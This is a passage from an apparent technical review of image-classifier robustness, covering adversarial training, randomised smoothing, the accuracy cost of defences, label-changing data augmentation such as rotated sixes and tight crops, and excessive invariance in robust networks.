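On CIFAR-10, with 50 million generated pictures, the method raised the robust accuracy of a transformer network from 71.3% to 72.0% and its clean accuracy from 94.4% to 95.1%. The gain in robust accuracy was larger without generated pictures, with a convolutional network rising from 55.3% to 57.7%. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 steps, the robust accuracy of a ConvNeXt network rose from 54.3% to 56.4%, and its clean accuracy also rose. Most methods in this field lower clean accuracy when they increase robustness, so improving both is notable even where the gains are small.

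Training on noisy pictures does not by itself explain the benefit of using a diffusion model's internal values. Huang and colleagues trained a copy of the model's encoder to classify noisy pictures, and used its internal values instead. A small network then reached 62.6% robust accuracy, compared with 63.4% without any such help and 64.1% with the real diffusion model. Learning to reconstruct pictures seems to produce more useful features than learning to classify them.

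These results are below the record. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists its leaders as of July 2026, and the top entry on every track uses MeanSparse, a method that Sajjad Amini and colleagues published in 2024. MeanSparse takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small deviations of its internal values from their averages, which leaves less for an attacker to exploit. The CIFAR-10 leader, with 75.28%, has the same design as the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues. No entry on the leaderboard is newer than 2024. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may just have stopped submitting.

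### Randomised smoothing

All the figures so far come from particular attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that no attack can break, and Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard version of that guarantee in 2019.

The method uses Gaussian noise twice. First, the developer trains a classifier on noisy copies of the training pictures, exactly as in ordinary noise augmentation. Then, to classify a new picture, the program makes many noisy copies of it, runs the classifier on each, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation *σ*, the top class wins a share *p_A* of the noisy copies and the runner-up wins *p_B*, then the vote cannot change for any alteration of the picture smaller than

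*R* = (*σ*/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p_A*) − Φ⁻¹(*p_B*))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. The size of an alteration is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. If *σ* is 0.5, the top class has a probability of 90% and the runner-up has 10%, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

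The number comes from the case of a straight boundary. If 10% of the noisy copies fall on the wrong side, the picture must lie 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, which is 0.64. Moving the picture half that distance towards the boundary raises the share on the wrong side to 26%, and moving it the full distance raises the share to 50%, where the vote ties. Cohen's team proved that an attacker must move the picture at least this far to change the vote, whatever the boundary's shape. The result holds however irregular the underlying classifier is, because the noise averages out its irregularities.

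The program cannot compute *p_A* exactly, so it estimates it from perhaps 100,000 noisy copies. It uses a cautious lower estimate so that the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. Using this lower estimate also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the estimate is about 99.993%, which gives a radius of 1.9 for *σ* = 0.5.

If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR picture by the same amount, a radius of 0.64 covers changes of just under 3 steps out of 255. Covering the usual 8 steps would take a radius of 1.74, and for that the top class would have to win 99.97% of the votes. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 0.64 covers less than half a step per value. The guarantee is more useful against an attacker who changes a few pixels strongly, because it depends only on the total length of the change.

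More noise gives larger radii for the same share of votes, but it also hides more of the picture. A standard deviation of 0.5 is half the brightness range and five times the strongest noise that Yin's team used in training. Noise this strong makes many small pictures hard to recognise, which lowers both the shares *p_A* and clean accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen's best classifier for a radius of 0.5 was correct and certified on 49% of the test pictures.

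Huang and colleagues note that defences with guarantees often take much longer to classify a picture, or withstand actual attacks less well, than networks trained adversarially with generated pictures. One line of work eases this trade-off by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. An ordinary, more accurate classifier can then be used for the voting, but every vote also requires a run of the diffusion model. Smoothing is the stronger choice where a proof matters more than speed, but adversarial training is still preferred for most uses.

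### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually compare a new network with earlier robust ones, so they may not show how much the defence reduces accuracy. Bunzel calculated this reduction for 186 networks from RobustBench. The table shows the leading network for each dataset and limit, and the highest clean accuracy of any network without adversarial training. The last column gives the average reduction across all the robust networks, in percentage points, relative to an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

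| Dataset and limit | Leader, robust | Leader, clean | Best ordinary network | Mean loss, similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps per value | 75.3 | 93.6 | 99.5 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 87.3 | 95.5 | 99.5 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps per value | 44.8 | 75.1 | 96.1 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4 steps per value | 62.1 | 78.8 | 91.0 | 8.5 |

The leaders trail the best ordinary networks by 4 to 21 points. This gap overstates how much the defence itself lowers performance, because the best ordinary networks also have newer designs and, in some cases, far more training data. But a developer who would otherwise deploy one of those networks still loses that much.

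The comparison between similar designs comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training, but it also has weaknesses. Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact design of about half of the networks and used a related design instead. Restricting the comparison to exact matches changes the CIFAR-100 figure from 17.5 to 14.0 points and the CIFAR-10 figures by about half a point or less. The ordinary networks also mostly follow older training recipes without generated pictures, which makes them weaker baselines. One robust ImageNet network scores 0.4 points higher than its ordinary counterpart, but the counterpart would probably improve with a modern recipe too, so this result doesn't show that robustness came without a loss of accuracy.

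The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk as training sets have grown. In 2020, the best robust network on CIFAR-10 trained without outside data had a clean accuracy of 85.3%. The current leader has 93.6%, and its robust accuracy is about 18 points higher than the 2020 network's. This fits the argument by Raghunathan's team that much of the conflict between clean and robust accuracy comes from too little data. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many real images per class, and its losses remain much larger.

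Another way to reduce the loss is to combine two networks. MixedNUTS, which Yatong Bai and colleagues published in 2024, mixes the predictions of a robust classifier with those of an ordinary one. It needs no further training, but the user has to run both networks on every picture. On the main CIFAR-10 track, it comes closest to the best ordinary network, 4.3 points behind.

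## When an altered image belongs to another class

A transformation is label-changing when careful human labellers would no longer give the copy the class of its original. This can happen in three ways, with different effects on training:

- The copy takes another class, as when a half turn makes a six into a nine. The network then trains on "six" for a picture that carries the label "nine" elsewhere in the training set, and it cannot fit both.
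- The copy becomes ambiguous. A close crop of white cloth could come from a bath towel or a pillow, and labellers would disagree about it. The label "bath towel" is not exactly wrong, but it implies a certainty that the picture no longer supports.
- The copy loses its class. A crop from a photograph of a horse may show only grass. Training then links grass with horses, which matters little if grass appears only in horse pictures and more if other pictures show sheep on it.

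Whether an altered image still shows its original class often depends on how strong the alteration is. *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (Angelakis and Rass, 2024) shows a CIFAR-10 horse after random crops that remove 30%, 60% and 90% of the picture's width and height. As the crops get tighter, more of the copies contain nothing that identifies a horse. A 90% crop leaves only 3 by 3 of the original 32 by 32 pixels.

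### Safe for one task, unsafe for another

Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville warn in *Deep Learning* (2016) that mirroring and half turns are unsuitable for the training images of a character-reading program, because it has to tell b from d and 6 from 9. In *A survey on Image Data Augmentation for Deep Learning* (2019), Connor Shorten and Taghi Khoshgoftaar define the safety of an augmentation as its likelihood of preserving the label. They note that mirroring and rotation are generally safe for telling cats from dogs but not for telling sixes from nines, though they consider rotations of up to about 20 degrees useful for digits.

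The same change to the same picture can be safe or unsafe, depending on what the classifier has to name.

| Change | Changes the label when the task is to | Keeps the label when the task is to |
|---|---|---|
| Half turn | read a 6 or a 9 | tell digits from letters on a coin |
| Mirroring | tell a left-turn sign from a right-turn sign | tell road signs from advertisements |
| Mirroring | say which lung has collapsed | say whether a lung has collapsed |
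| Change of hue | tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones | tell tomatoes from bananas by shape |

Mirroring a chest X-ray can produce an unusual image even when the label stays correct. A mirrored X-ray of a collapsed lung still shows a collapsed lung, but it also shows the heart on the wrong side of the chest, which is rare in real patients. If the classifier also has to detect misplaced hearts, a mirrored copy of a normal X-ray is mislabelled if it keeps the label "normal".

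The safety of an augmentation also varies between classes in the same dataset. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) took pairs of ImageNet pictures from the same class, altered one of them, and measured whether a network's internal features for the two became more alike. If they did, the alteration resembled a natural difference within the class. The best single transformation for all classes raised similarity by only 0.02%, while choosing the best one for each class raised it by 3.36%. For velvet and wool the best was rotation, which makes sense because cloth has no right way up. However, they found no significant gain in accuracy when they trained a network with different augmentation for each class.

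### Sixes and nines in numbers

A small calculation shows how much damage a label-changing rotation can do. Suppose the ten digits are equally common and a six turned to within 30 degrees of upside down looks the same as a nine. A picture counts as nine-like if it is either such a six or a nine within 30 degrees of upright.

First, suppose the program rotates every training digit by a random angle from the full circle. The nine-like range covers 60 of 360 degrees, so one sixth of the nines and one sixth of the sixes fall in it. A nine-like picture is therefore equally likely to have either label. The same is true at every other angle, because a six in any position matches a nine turned half a circle further. Even the best classifier gets only half of the sixes and nines right on digits rotated this way. If it gets the other eight digits all right, its accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%.

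Now let the program rotate only half of the pictures and leave the rest upright. All the unrotated nines are nine-like, and so is a sixth of the rotated ones, which makes ½ + 1/12 = 7/12 of all nines. Only 1/12 of the sixes are nine-like. The correct label therefore appears on seven of every eight nine-like pictures, or 87.5%. In general, if the program rotates a share *q* of the pictures, the correct label's share is

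(1 − *q* + *q*/6) / (1 − *q* + *q*/3)

The next table also gives the lowest average loss that any network can reach on these pictures. Without rotation it would be zero.

| Share of pictures rotated | Correct label on nine-like pictures | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 95% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.38 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.56 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.69 |

As long as some digits stay upright, "nine" remains the most common label for an upright nine, so clean accuracy need not fall. Confidence falls, however, because a network that minimises the loss gives "nine" a probability of only 87.5% when half of the digits are rotated. If a bank had a clerk check every digit that its program read with less than 90% confidence, the clerk would have to check every six and nine, even though the program had read them all correctly.

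Limiting the angle also helps. Under these assumptions, a six cannot look like a nine until the program turns it by more than 150 degrees. Sideways digits become ambiguous at smaller angles, because a six turned 90 degrees clockwise looks the same as a nine turned 90 degrees anticlockwise. A range of up to 120 degrees in either direction would therefore make the network confuse sideways sixes and nines, but not upright ones.

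An upside-down handwritten six often still differs from a nine. Many people write a nine with a straight stem and a six with a curved one, and the loops often differ in size. On rotated MNIST, the ordinary convolutional network listed in *REViT* scored well above 90%. If the digits are rotated through the full circle, as in the usual version of that dataset, that score would be impossible with indistinguishable sixes and nines. Printed digits are harder to tell apart. On a seven-segment display an upside-down six is exactly a nine, and manufacturers of billiard balls underline both numbers so that players can distinguish them.

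### Blends that look like a third class

Mixup blends two images and their labels, which assumes that the blended image shows something of each class. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, found blends of handwritten digits for which this assumption fails. An equal blend of a one and a five can look like an eight, but its label is 50% "one" and 50% "five".

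They call the problem manifold intrusion. The manifold is the set of valid pictures, which fills only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values. Most blends fall outside it, where no true class exists and mixup is free to set any target. The conflict arises when a blend falls inside:

1. Every valid picture has exactly one class, so its correct target gives that class a probability of 1.
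2. A blend of two pictures from different classes has a target that splits the probability between them.
3. If the blend coincides with a valid picture, the same point has two different targets, and no classifier can fit both.

The result is underfitting, meaning the network cannot match even its training data. By this definition, a blend of a cat and a dog that looks exactly like a real cat is also an intrusion. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) uses the term more narrowly, for blends that belong to a different class from both originals.

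The proof does not show how often this happens. A half-and-half blend is half as bright wherever only one of the two digits has ink, so the false eight has patchy grey strokes that real eights lack, and a network could learn to tell them apart. Guo and colleagues also trained networks on a fifth of CIFAR-100 and found that mixup lowered accuracy when the setting that controls the mixing proportions was badly chosen. They believe intrusion caused much of the drop, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes, such as too few of the training pictures looking like real photographs.

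Their remedy, AdaMixUp, learns which proportions are safe for each pair of pictures instead of using one setting for the whole dataset. It trains two additional networks alongside the classifier. The policy region generator looks at the pictures and proposes a range of mixing proportions. The intrusion discriminator then predicts whether a blend from that range would collide with a real picture. All three networks minimise one combined loss:

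loss on the original pictures + loss on the blends + intrusion loss

A wide range of mixing ratios constrains the classifier more, which helps against overfitting, but it also makes a blend more likely to match a real image from another class. For a one and a five, a good range would leave out the middle, where the blend looks like an eight. AdaMixUp can also blend more than two images.

Guo and colleagues report that AdaMixUp beat ordinary mixup on several datasets. This only modestly supports their explanation, because *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* reports that Manifold Mixup, a simpler method with no check for intrusion, did as well or better. Manifold Mixup blends the network's internal values at a randomly chosen layer instead of the pixels. Local Mixup, from *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022), gives less weight to blends of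 pictures that lie far apart, because a line between two near neighbours is less likely to cross a third class.

### Classes that lose accuracy when others gain

Random cropping is the most closely studied case for photographs. The usual ImageNet procedure, random resized crop, picks a window covering between 8% and 100% of the picture, changes its proportions slightly and enlarges it to full size. An 8% window can show an object at about 12.5 times its original area, or may miss it altogether.

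In tests by Bouchacourt and colleagues, training with cropping raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 63.5% to 70.1%, but 12.3% of the 1,000 classes did worse, some by as much as 22 percentage points. The team compared five networks trained with cropping against five trained without it, so the results don't depend on a single run. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so one picture changes a class's accuracy by two points, and many of the small losses could be due to chance. A loss of 22 points, or eleven pictures, is much less likely to be. The researchers looked for a pattern in the affected classes and found none.

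*The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) drew attention to a wider problem with choosing the augmentation strength that gives the best average accuracy, as developers usually do. The average can hide large losses in a few classes. The harm can also carry over when a network is reused. Balestriero and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and then used it on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Adding random crops during pre-training reduced accuracy on one class from 70% to 30%. That class was picked from a very large number, so the drop shows how bad the harm can get rather than what is typical.

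They also found that weight decay, which penalises large parameters, affects some classes more than others. Weight decay leaves every image and label unchanged, so wrong labels cannot fully explain why some classes lose accuracy. Anything that makes a network simpler may remove distinctions that only a few classes need.

### Car crops that look like wheels

Polina Kirichenko and colleagues studied the accuracy lost to cropping in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2023). They trained ResNet-50 networks with different minimum crop sizes, from 8% of the picture to 100% (no cropping). For each class, they compared the accuracy at 8%, the default and strongest setting, with the best accuracy at any setting.

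Part of the apparent harm came from the test labels. ImageNet gives each picture one label, even if it shows several objects or two class names fit equally well. Kirichenko's team repeated the analysis with corrected labels, which human annotators had checked and which allow several right answers per picture. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11. For the 50 classes with the largest original losses, the average loss shrank from 5 points to 1. With the original labels, accuracy on "barn spider" had fallen from 63% to 47% between mild and strong cropping, but with the corrected labels, strong cropping gave the best result for that class.

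The remaining losses follow from overlap between classes. A tight crop of a car may show little more than a wheel, but the program still labels it "car". Pictures from the class "wheel" look much like this crop, so the network learns to predict "car" for some of them. Accuracy on "wheel" then falls, even though every crop of a wheel has the right label. The loss appears in a different class from the wrong labels, which may be why Bouchacourt's team found no pattern when they looked only at the affected classes.

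Kirichenko's team sorted the confusions in the most affected classes into four types:

| Type of confusion | Share | Example | What strong cropping does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar but distinct objects | 53% | frying pan and wok | leaves only shared features or surroundings |
| Objects that appear together | 21% | academic gown and mortarboard | can remove the labelled object and leave the other |
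| Nearly identical classes | 16% | sunglass and sunglasses | tips the answer towards one of two acceptable names |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | bath towel and pillow | leaves only similar surfaces |

Only confusions between nearly identical classes are harmless. For "sunglass", 87% of the pictures also count as "sunglasses" under the corrected labels, so either answer is usually right. But a network that answers "academic gown" for a picture of a mortarboard alone has made a real mistake. Confusions between unrelated objects are the least common but the most worrying, because they arise specifically from strong augmentation. Random colour changes and RandAugment had similar effects, often on pairs of classes that differ in colour or texture, and mixup on CIFAR-100 increased confusion within groups of related classes.

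This account suggests which classes to treat more gently. Balestriero and colleagues had tried removing random crops from the classes that lost accuracy, and it didn't help. If the account is right, it could hardly have worked, because leaving the wheels uncropped does nothing about the car crops that look like wheels. Kirichenko's team instead looked for classes that the network had begun to name too often. For a class *l* and a lower limit *s* on crop size, let *FP_l(s)* be the number of pictures from other classes that the network calls *l*, and *FN_l(s)* the number of pictures from *l* that it calls something else. The team picked the classes for which *FP_l* had risen most under strong cropping, and gave each the limit

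*s\** = arg min_*s* [*FP_l(s)* + *FN_l(s)*]

which is the setting with the fewest mistakes of both kinds. Counting both kinds matters because a car class without any cropping would produce fewer false wheels but would itself become harder to recognise. All other classes kept the strong crops. The table shows accuracy in per cent by the original labels.

| Cropping | All classes | 50 most affected | Other 950 |
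|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class (8%) | 76.8 | 53.9 | 78.0 |
| Mild for every class (60%) | 74.7 | 59.1 | 75.5 |
| None for classes that lost accuracy | 76.1 | 43.0 | 77.9 |
| Adjusted for 10 overused classes | 76.7 | 55.0 | 77.8 |
| Adjusted for 50 overused classes | 76.7 | 56.3 | 77.8 |

Removing the crops from the affected classes lowered their accuracy by almost 11 points. Adjusting the overused classes instead raised accuracy on the affected ones by 2.4 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.1 points. This contrast is good evidence for the overlap account, because both changes single out a limited set of classes but only the second follows from that account. Adjusting just ten classes in the same way improved a small vision transformer by about 3 points on its affected classes.

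This remedy is only partial, recovering a little under half of the 5.2 points that the affected group would gain from mild cropping for every class. It also requires first training several networks at different cropping strengths to find which classes strong crops make the network predict too often. The team apparently measured the improvement on the same ImageNet validation images it had used to count mistakes, so the gain on new images may be somewhat smaller.

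### Smaller pictures and a different limit for each class

Angelakis and Rass tested whether the effect occurs outside ImageNet. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes in ten classes. For each strength *α*, they cropped pictures to a window whose sides were 1 − *α* times the original length, so *α* = 50% keeps a quarter of the area. They then enlarged the window to full size and mirrored some of the pictures at random. Each result is an average over four networks.

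On CIFAR-10, mean accuracy peaked at 76.4% with *α* = 10%, then fell until *α* reached 70% and levelled off at around 21%. On Fashion-MNIST, no single strength suited both sandals and coats. Accuracy on sandals rose until *α* = 36%, where it reached 99.4%, but accuracy on coats started to fall from 86% at *α* = 10% and was close to zero by 43%. A piece of a coat could come from a pullover or a shirt, whereas sandals still look like footwear with straps when only part of them is visible.

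The type of network made some difference. With a Swin transformer, which processes a picture in small patches, the rapid fall for coats began at 30% instead of 23%, and for dresses at 47% instead of 40%. The Swin transformer's best accuracy was slightly below the ResNet-50's. EfficientNetV2S, another convolutional network, began to fail on dresses at about 30%, earlier than the ResNet-50.

Lost labels probably don't account for all of these declines. At a given *α*, every training picture was a window of the same size, enlarged by the same factor, whereas the test pictures were whole. A network trained at *α* = 43% was trained only on clothes magnified to nearly twice their normal width. Random resized crop on ImageNet includes windows of all sizes up to the whole picture, so the mismatch there is smaller. The mismatch alone can lower accuracy. When Bouchacourt and colleagues kept the ImageNet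 range of 8% to 100% but drew mostly small windows, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, and they attribute the drop to the difference in apparent object size between training and testing.

A result on CIFAR-100 supports the advice from Kirichenko's team to count false positives. Without mirroring, "shark" reached its best accuracy, 59%, at *α* = 86%, where the network trained on enlarged patches of 4 by 4 pixels. Nobody could recognise a shark from such a patch, so a more plausible explanation is that the network had learned to answer "shark" for almost anything blue. It would then do well on shark pictures but mislabel other sea animals as sharks.

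Angelakis and Rass recommend a way to find such limits with less computation before a full training run. A developer trains a few networks at widely spaced augmentation strengths, plots the accuracy of each class, and repeats the test with finer steps only where the curves start to fall. In their experiments this took 112 networks instead of 1,860. Given the shark result, the plots should include false positives too.

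### Augmentation when some labels are already wrong

Training sets often contain wrong labels before augmentation, and every altered copy of a mislabelled image inherits the mistake. In *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, a preprint under peer review, Zheng and Teng (2026) examine when augmentation makes this worse. They conclude that the risks of augmenting mislabelled data may outweigh the benefits.

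One of their theorems limits how far the training loss can end up above the lowest loss possible on clean, unaltered data. After *K* training steps, the gap is at most a constant times

1/√*K* + *σ*Δ_x + *ησ*Δ_y

Here *η* is the share of wrong labels, Δ_y is the average size of a label error, Δ_x is the average distance between a picture and its altered copy, and *σ* is the steepness of the loss. Longer training shrinks only the first term. If a developer can accept a gap of *ε*, the tolerable share of wrong labels is roughly

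*η* < (*ε* − *σ*Δ_x) / (*σ*Δ_y)

With *σ* = 1, Δ_y = 1 and *ε* = 0.3, the limit is 30% without augmentation, 20% if copies lie at an average distance of 0.1, and zero if that distance is 0.3. Zheng and Teng conclude from this that augmentation always lowers the tolerance for wrong labels.

The formula does not support such a strong claim. It gives an upper limit on the gap, and a higher limit does not mean a larger gap. It also measures the harm from augmentation by how far a copy moves from its original, whether or not the class has changed. Moving a dog a few pixels to the left changes nearly every pixel value but leaves the label correct, so the formula would give a large value for harm when there may be none.

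A second theorem tries to say when augmentation spreads wrong labels. Its most usable condition compares Δ_x with a margin *r(x)*, the distance beyond which the classifier's prediction fails:

Δ_x / *r(x)* ≥ (*ση*_max + *ϵ*) / *M*

where *η*_max is the largest error expected from wrong labels without augmentation, *ϵ* is the small loss that remains after training on the altered data, and *M* is the largest possible loss. The idea is reasonable for added noise, since a copy that has moved far past the decision boundary carries its label into another class's territory. It fits crops, shifts and mirror images poorly, because the theorem assumes that every picture farther away than *r(x)* gets a wrong answer, and a good classifier names a shifted dog correctly at a large distance in pixel terms. Zheng and Teng did no experiments, and they warn that the proofs may contain minor errors.

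Zheng and Teng's work is less informative than the experiments that prompted it, in which Pereira and colleagues (2022) trained networks with several kinds of augmentation on data with wrong labels. According to Zheng and Teng, augmentation could improve results substantially even when 80% of the labels were wrong, as long as the errors did not depend on what the pictures showed. They find this surprising because they expect learning to succeed only if fewer than half of the labels are wrong. But that limit applies to two classes. With ten classes and errors spread evenly, the correct label is still the most common one for each class when 80% of the labels are wrong.

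When the errors depended on the pictures' content, augmentation helped little and sometimes did harm. Augmentation that changes a picture's true class produces this kind of error. Upside-down sixes look like nines, and tight crops of cars often look like wheels, so the errors are concentrated in particular pictures instead of being spread evenly over the classes.

Zheng and Teng also use an established inequality from information theory. Applying the same random transformation to several collections of pictures cannot increase the statistical difference between them. Zheng and Teng apply this to pictures from different sources, but it also holds for pictures from different classes. Turning every digit by exactly 180 degrees keeps sixes and nines as distinct as before, because the turn can be reversed. Turning each digit by a random angle loses the information about its original orientation,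 and under the assumptions of the calculation above, the two classes become identical. Random augmentation can therefore never make the underlying classes easier to tell apart. It can still raise accuracy, because a network with limited training data may gain more from seeing varied pictures than it loses from the overlap.

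## Classifiers that ignore real changes of class

Augmentation trains a classifier to ignore certain changes to an image, even if some of them change the image's true class. For example, a digit classifier trained to ignore 180-degree rotations may still answer "six" after someone rotates a six into a nine. Giving the same answer when the true class has changed is called excessive invariance. It is the opposite of brittleness, and a classifier with this fault can pass a test that only checks whether its answer stays the same.

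### Different pictures with identical probabilities

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied the information a classifier ignores. An ordinary network discards information at every stage, so the picture can't be recovered from its output. They therefore built an invertible network, *F*, whose output has as many numbers as the picture and determines it exactly. On ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the class scores, *z_s*, which are converted into probabilities. The remaining numbers, *z_n*, are not used to choose the class. The network misclassified 29.5% of the ImageNet validation pictures, about as many as a ResNet-18.

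The team took the class scores from one picture *A* and the unused numbers from another picture *B*, then ran the network backwards on the combination:

*x\** = *F*⁻¹(*z_s(A)*, *z_n(B)*)

The resulting image looked like *B*, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as *A*. Jacobsen and colleagues got much the same result with a standard ResNet-152, so the first network's unusual design was not the cause. With the ResNet, they adjusted one picture step by step until its class scores nearly matched those of another.

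They attribute the fault largely to the training loss, which does little to make a network use other features once it has found one that predicts the label. To test this, they added a single pixel to each MNIST training digit, whose position indicated the class. A ResNet then made no errors in training, but misclassified 73.8% of the test digits when the pixel was missing, because it had learned to rely on the pixel instead of the digit.

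Their remedy trains a second classifier to predict the label from the unused numbers, while the main network learns to prevent this. Information about the class then has to go into the scores. The remedy lowered the invertible network's error from 57.1% to 34.7% in the pixel test, and from 73.7% to 60.0% in a harder version where the background texture gave away the class during training. Even so, the network still ignored much of the information that identifies a digit.

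None of these networks had adversarial training, so excessive invariance can arise without it. However, Jacobsen's definition doesn't limit how much the image may change. If invariance is judged only by the predicted class, any ordinary mistake therefore counts as excessive invariance. For example, if a classifier misclassifies a three as an eight, that three counts as an altered version of every eight it classifies correctly.

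### Two kinds of error within one limit

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) closed this loophole by limiting how much the picture can change, as research on pixel attacks does. Let *x* be a picture that the classifier *f* gets right, *c* its true class, and *x\** an altered picture with ‖*x\** − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*.

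- *x\** is a sensitivity adversarial example if *f(x\*)* ≠ *f(x)*. This is the usual kind, and the definition assumes that no change within the limit alters the true class.
- *x\** is an invariance adversarial example if *f(x\*)* = *f(x)* although *c(x\*)* ≠ *c(x)*, and *x\** still belongs to one of the classes. A picture that has become unrecognisable does not count.

Pixel distance doesn't match human judgement. If it did, every picture of the same class would lie closer to *x* than any picture of another class, and both kinds of error would be avoidable. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. The change had a Euclidean length of 19, and random noise of the same length is almost invisible.

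Let *ε\*(x)* be the size of the smallest change that gives *x* another class. Any fixed limit on the size of changes a network is trained to ignore exposes it to at least one of two errors. If the limit is below *ε\*(x)*, the network may still fail on larger changes that are harmless, such as the noise on the goldfinch. If the limit is above *ε\*(x)*, a network that meets it must give the wrong answer for at least one picture that has changed class.

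A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but finding one is as hard as classification itself. If pictures of the same class were always closer together than pictures of different classes, we could keep one labelled example of each class and classify any new picture correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

A limit below the smallest *ε\*(x)* in the data never requires a wrong answer, so this argument does not show that every limit does harm. But such a limit leaves the classifier unprotected against larger changes that preserve the true class. Experiments are needed to show whether researchers had already used limits above the smallest *ε\*(x)*.

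### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks withstood fairly large pixel changes. Their first attack could change a few pixels by any amount:

1. For a test digit such as an eight, the program took the training digits of all other classes and made altered copies, with rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 6 pixels, and some slanting and resizing.
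2. It picked the copy closest to the eight, perhaps a three, and marked the pixels where the two differed by more than half the brightness range.
3. It grouped these pixels into clusters and tried adding every combination of clusters to the eight. Some clusters turn the eight into a three, while others only thicken a line.
4. A generative network scored how much each result looked like a real digit of the new class, which allowed the program to choose one without human help.

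Leaving out unnecessary clusters halved the number of changed pixels. The successful pictures differed from their originals in 26 of 784 pixels on average.

The second attack could change every pixel, but by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Within that limit, it made the test digit as similar as possible to an altered copy of another digit. One of the researchers also changed 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limits.

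Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw a picture agreed on a label other than the original.

| Limit | Made by | Pictures with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered) | – | 0% |
| Few pixels, any amount | Program | 55% |
| 0.3 per pixel | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 per pixel | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 per pixel | Program | 37% |
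| 0.4 per pixel | Hand | 88% |

The difference between 37% and 88% shows how much the program missed. At a limit of 0.4, the researcher could turn nearly every digit they edited into another one. However, the 70% rule lets through pictures that are less clear than real digits. All the evaluators gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits.

### Robust networks that disagree with people

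The next table shows the percentage of pictures on which each network gave the same answer as people. Every column except the first covers only pictures that people had given a new label. Binary-ABS, a defence by Schott and colleagues, had 60% robust accuracy at a limit of 0.4 when measured against the original labels.

| Network | Unaltered | Few pixels | 0.3 per pixel | 0.4 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
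| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 99 | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| Adversarial training, limit 0.3 | 99 | 56 | 0 | 16 |
| Binary-ABS | 99 | 47 | 0 | 8 |

The ordinary network did badly, and the defended ones did worse. Agreement is lower at 0.3 than at 0.4 because a smaller change is less likely to alter a network's answer. The samples are small, with only about 21 pictures in the column for 0.3, so 33% means seven pictures. A difference between seven and zero is unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller differences in that column would mean little.

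The team also trained a series of networks against pixel changes of increasing size. The larger the training limit, the less often the network agreed with people on the altered digits. Training also reduced this agreement on changes too large for it to protect against. A network trained for a limit of 0.3 had 92% robust accuracy at that limit but only 7% at 0.4, while a network trained for a limit of 0.2 agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

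The clearest case is a defence with a mathematical guarantee. Huan Zhang and colleagues trained a network and proved that, for 87% of the test digits, it would still give the correct original label after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on their 100 automatically altered digits at that limit. It gave the original label for 96% of them but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%.

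People had relabelled 37% of the first set and 88% of the second, so a classifier that never changed its answer would do about as well. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same, not that the true class does. Randomised smoothing gives the same kind of guarantee.

### Why ordinary tests miss the fault

A network can ignore changes of class and still classify 99% of ordinary digits correctly. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that predict the class in a tidy dataset but don't define it. In a simplified version of their example, each "picture" has a feature *x₁*, equal to 0.5 or −0.5, whose sign is the true class. A second feature *x₂*, equal to 1 or −1, has the same sign as *x₁* in 99% of the dataset but is nearly unrelated to the class elsewhere.

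Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.6. A classifier that uses *x₁* can then always be made to contradict the original labels, because 0.5 − 0.6 is negative. One that uses *x₂* keeps 99% accuracy, because 1 − 0.6 is still positive. Adversarial training with this limit therefore favours *x₂*. But moving *x₁* from 0.5 to −0.1 changes the true class, and the resulting classifier ignores that change.

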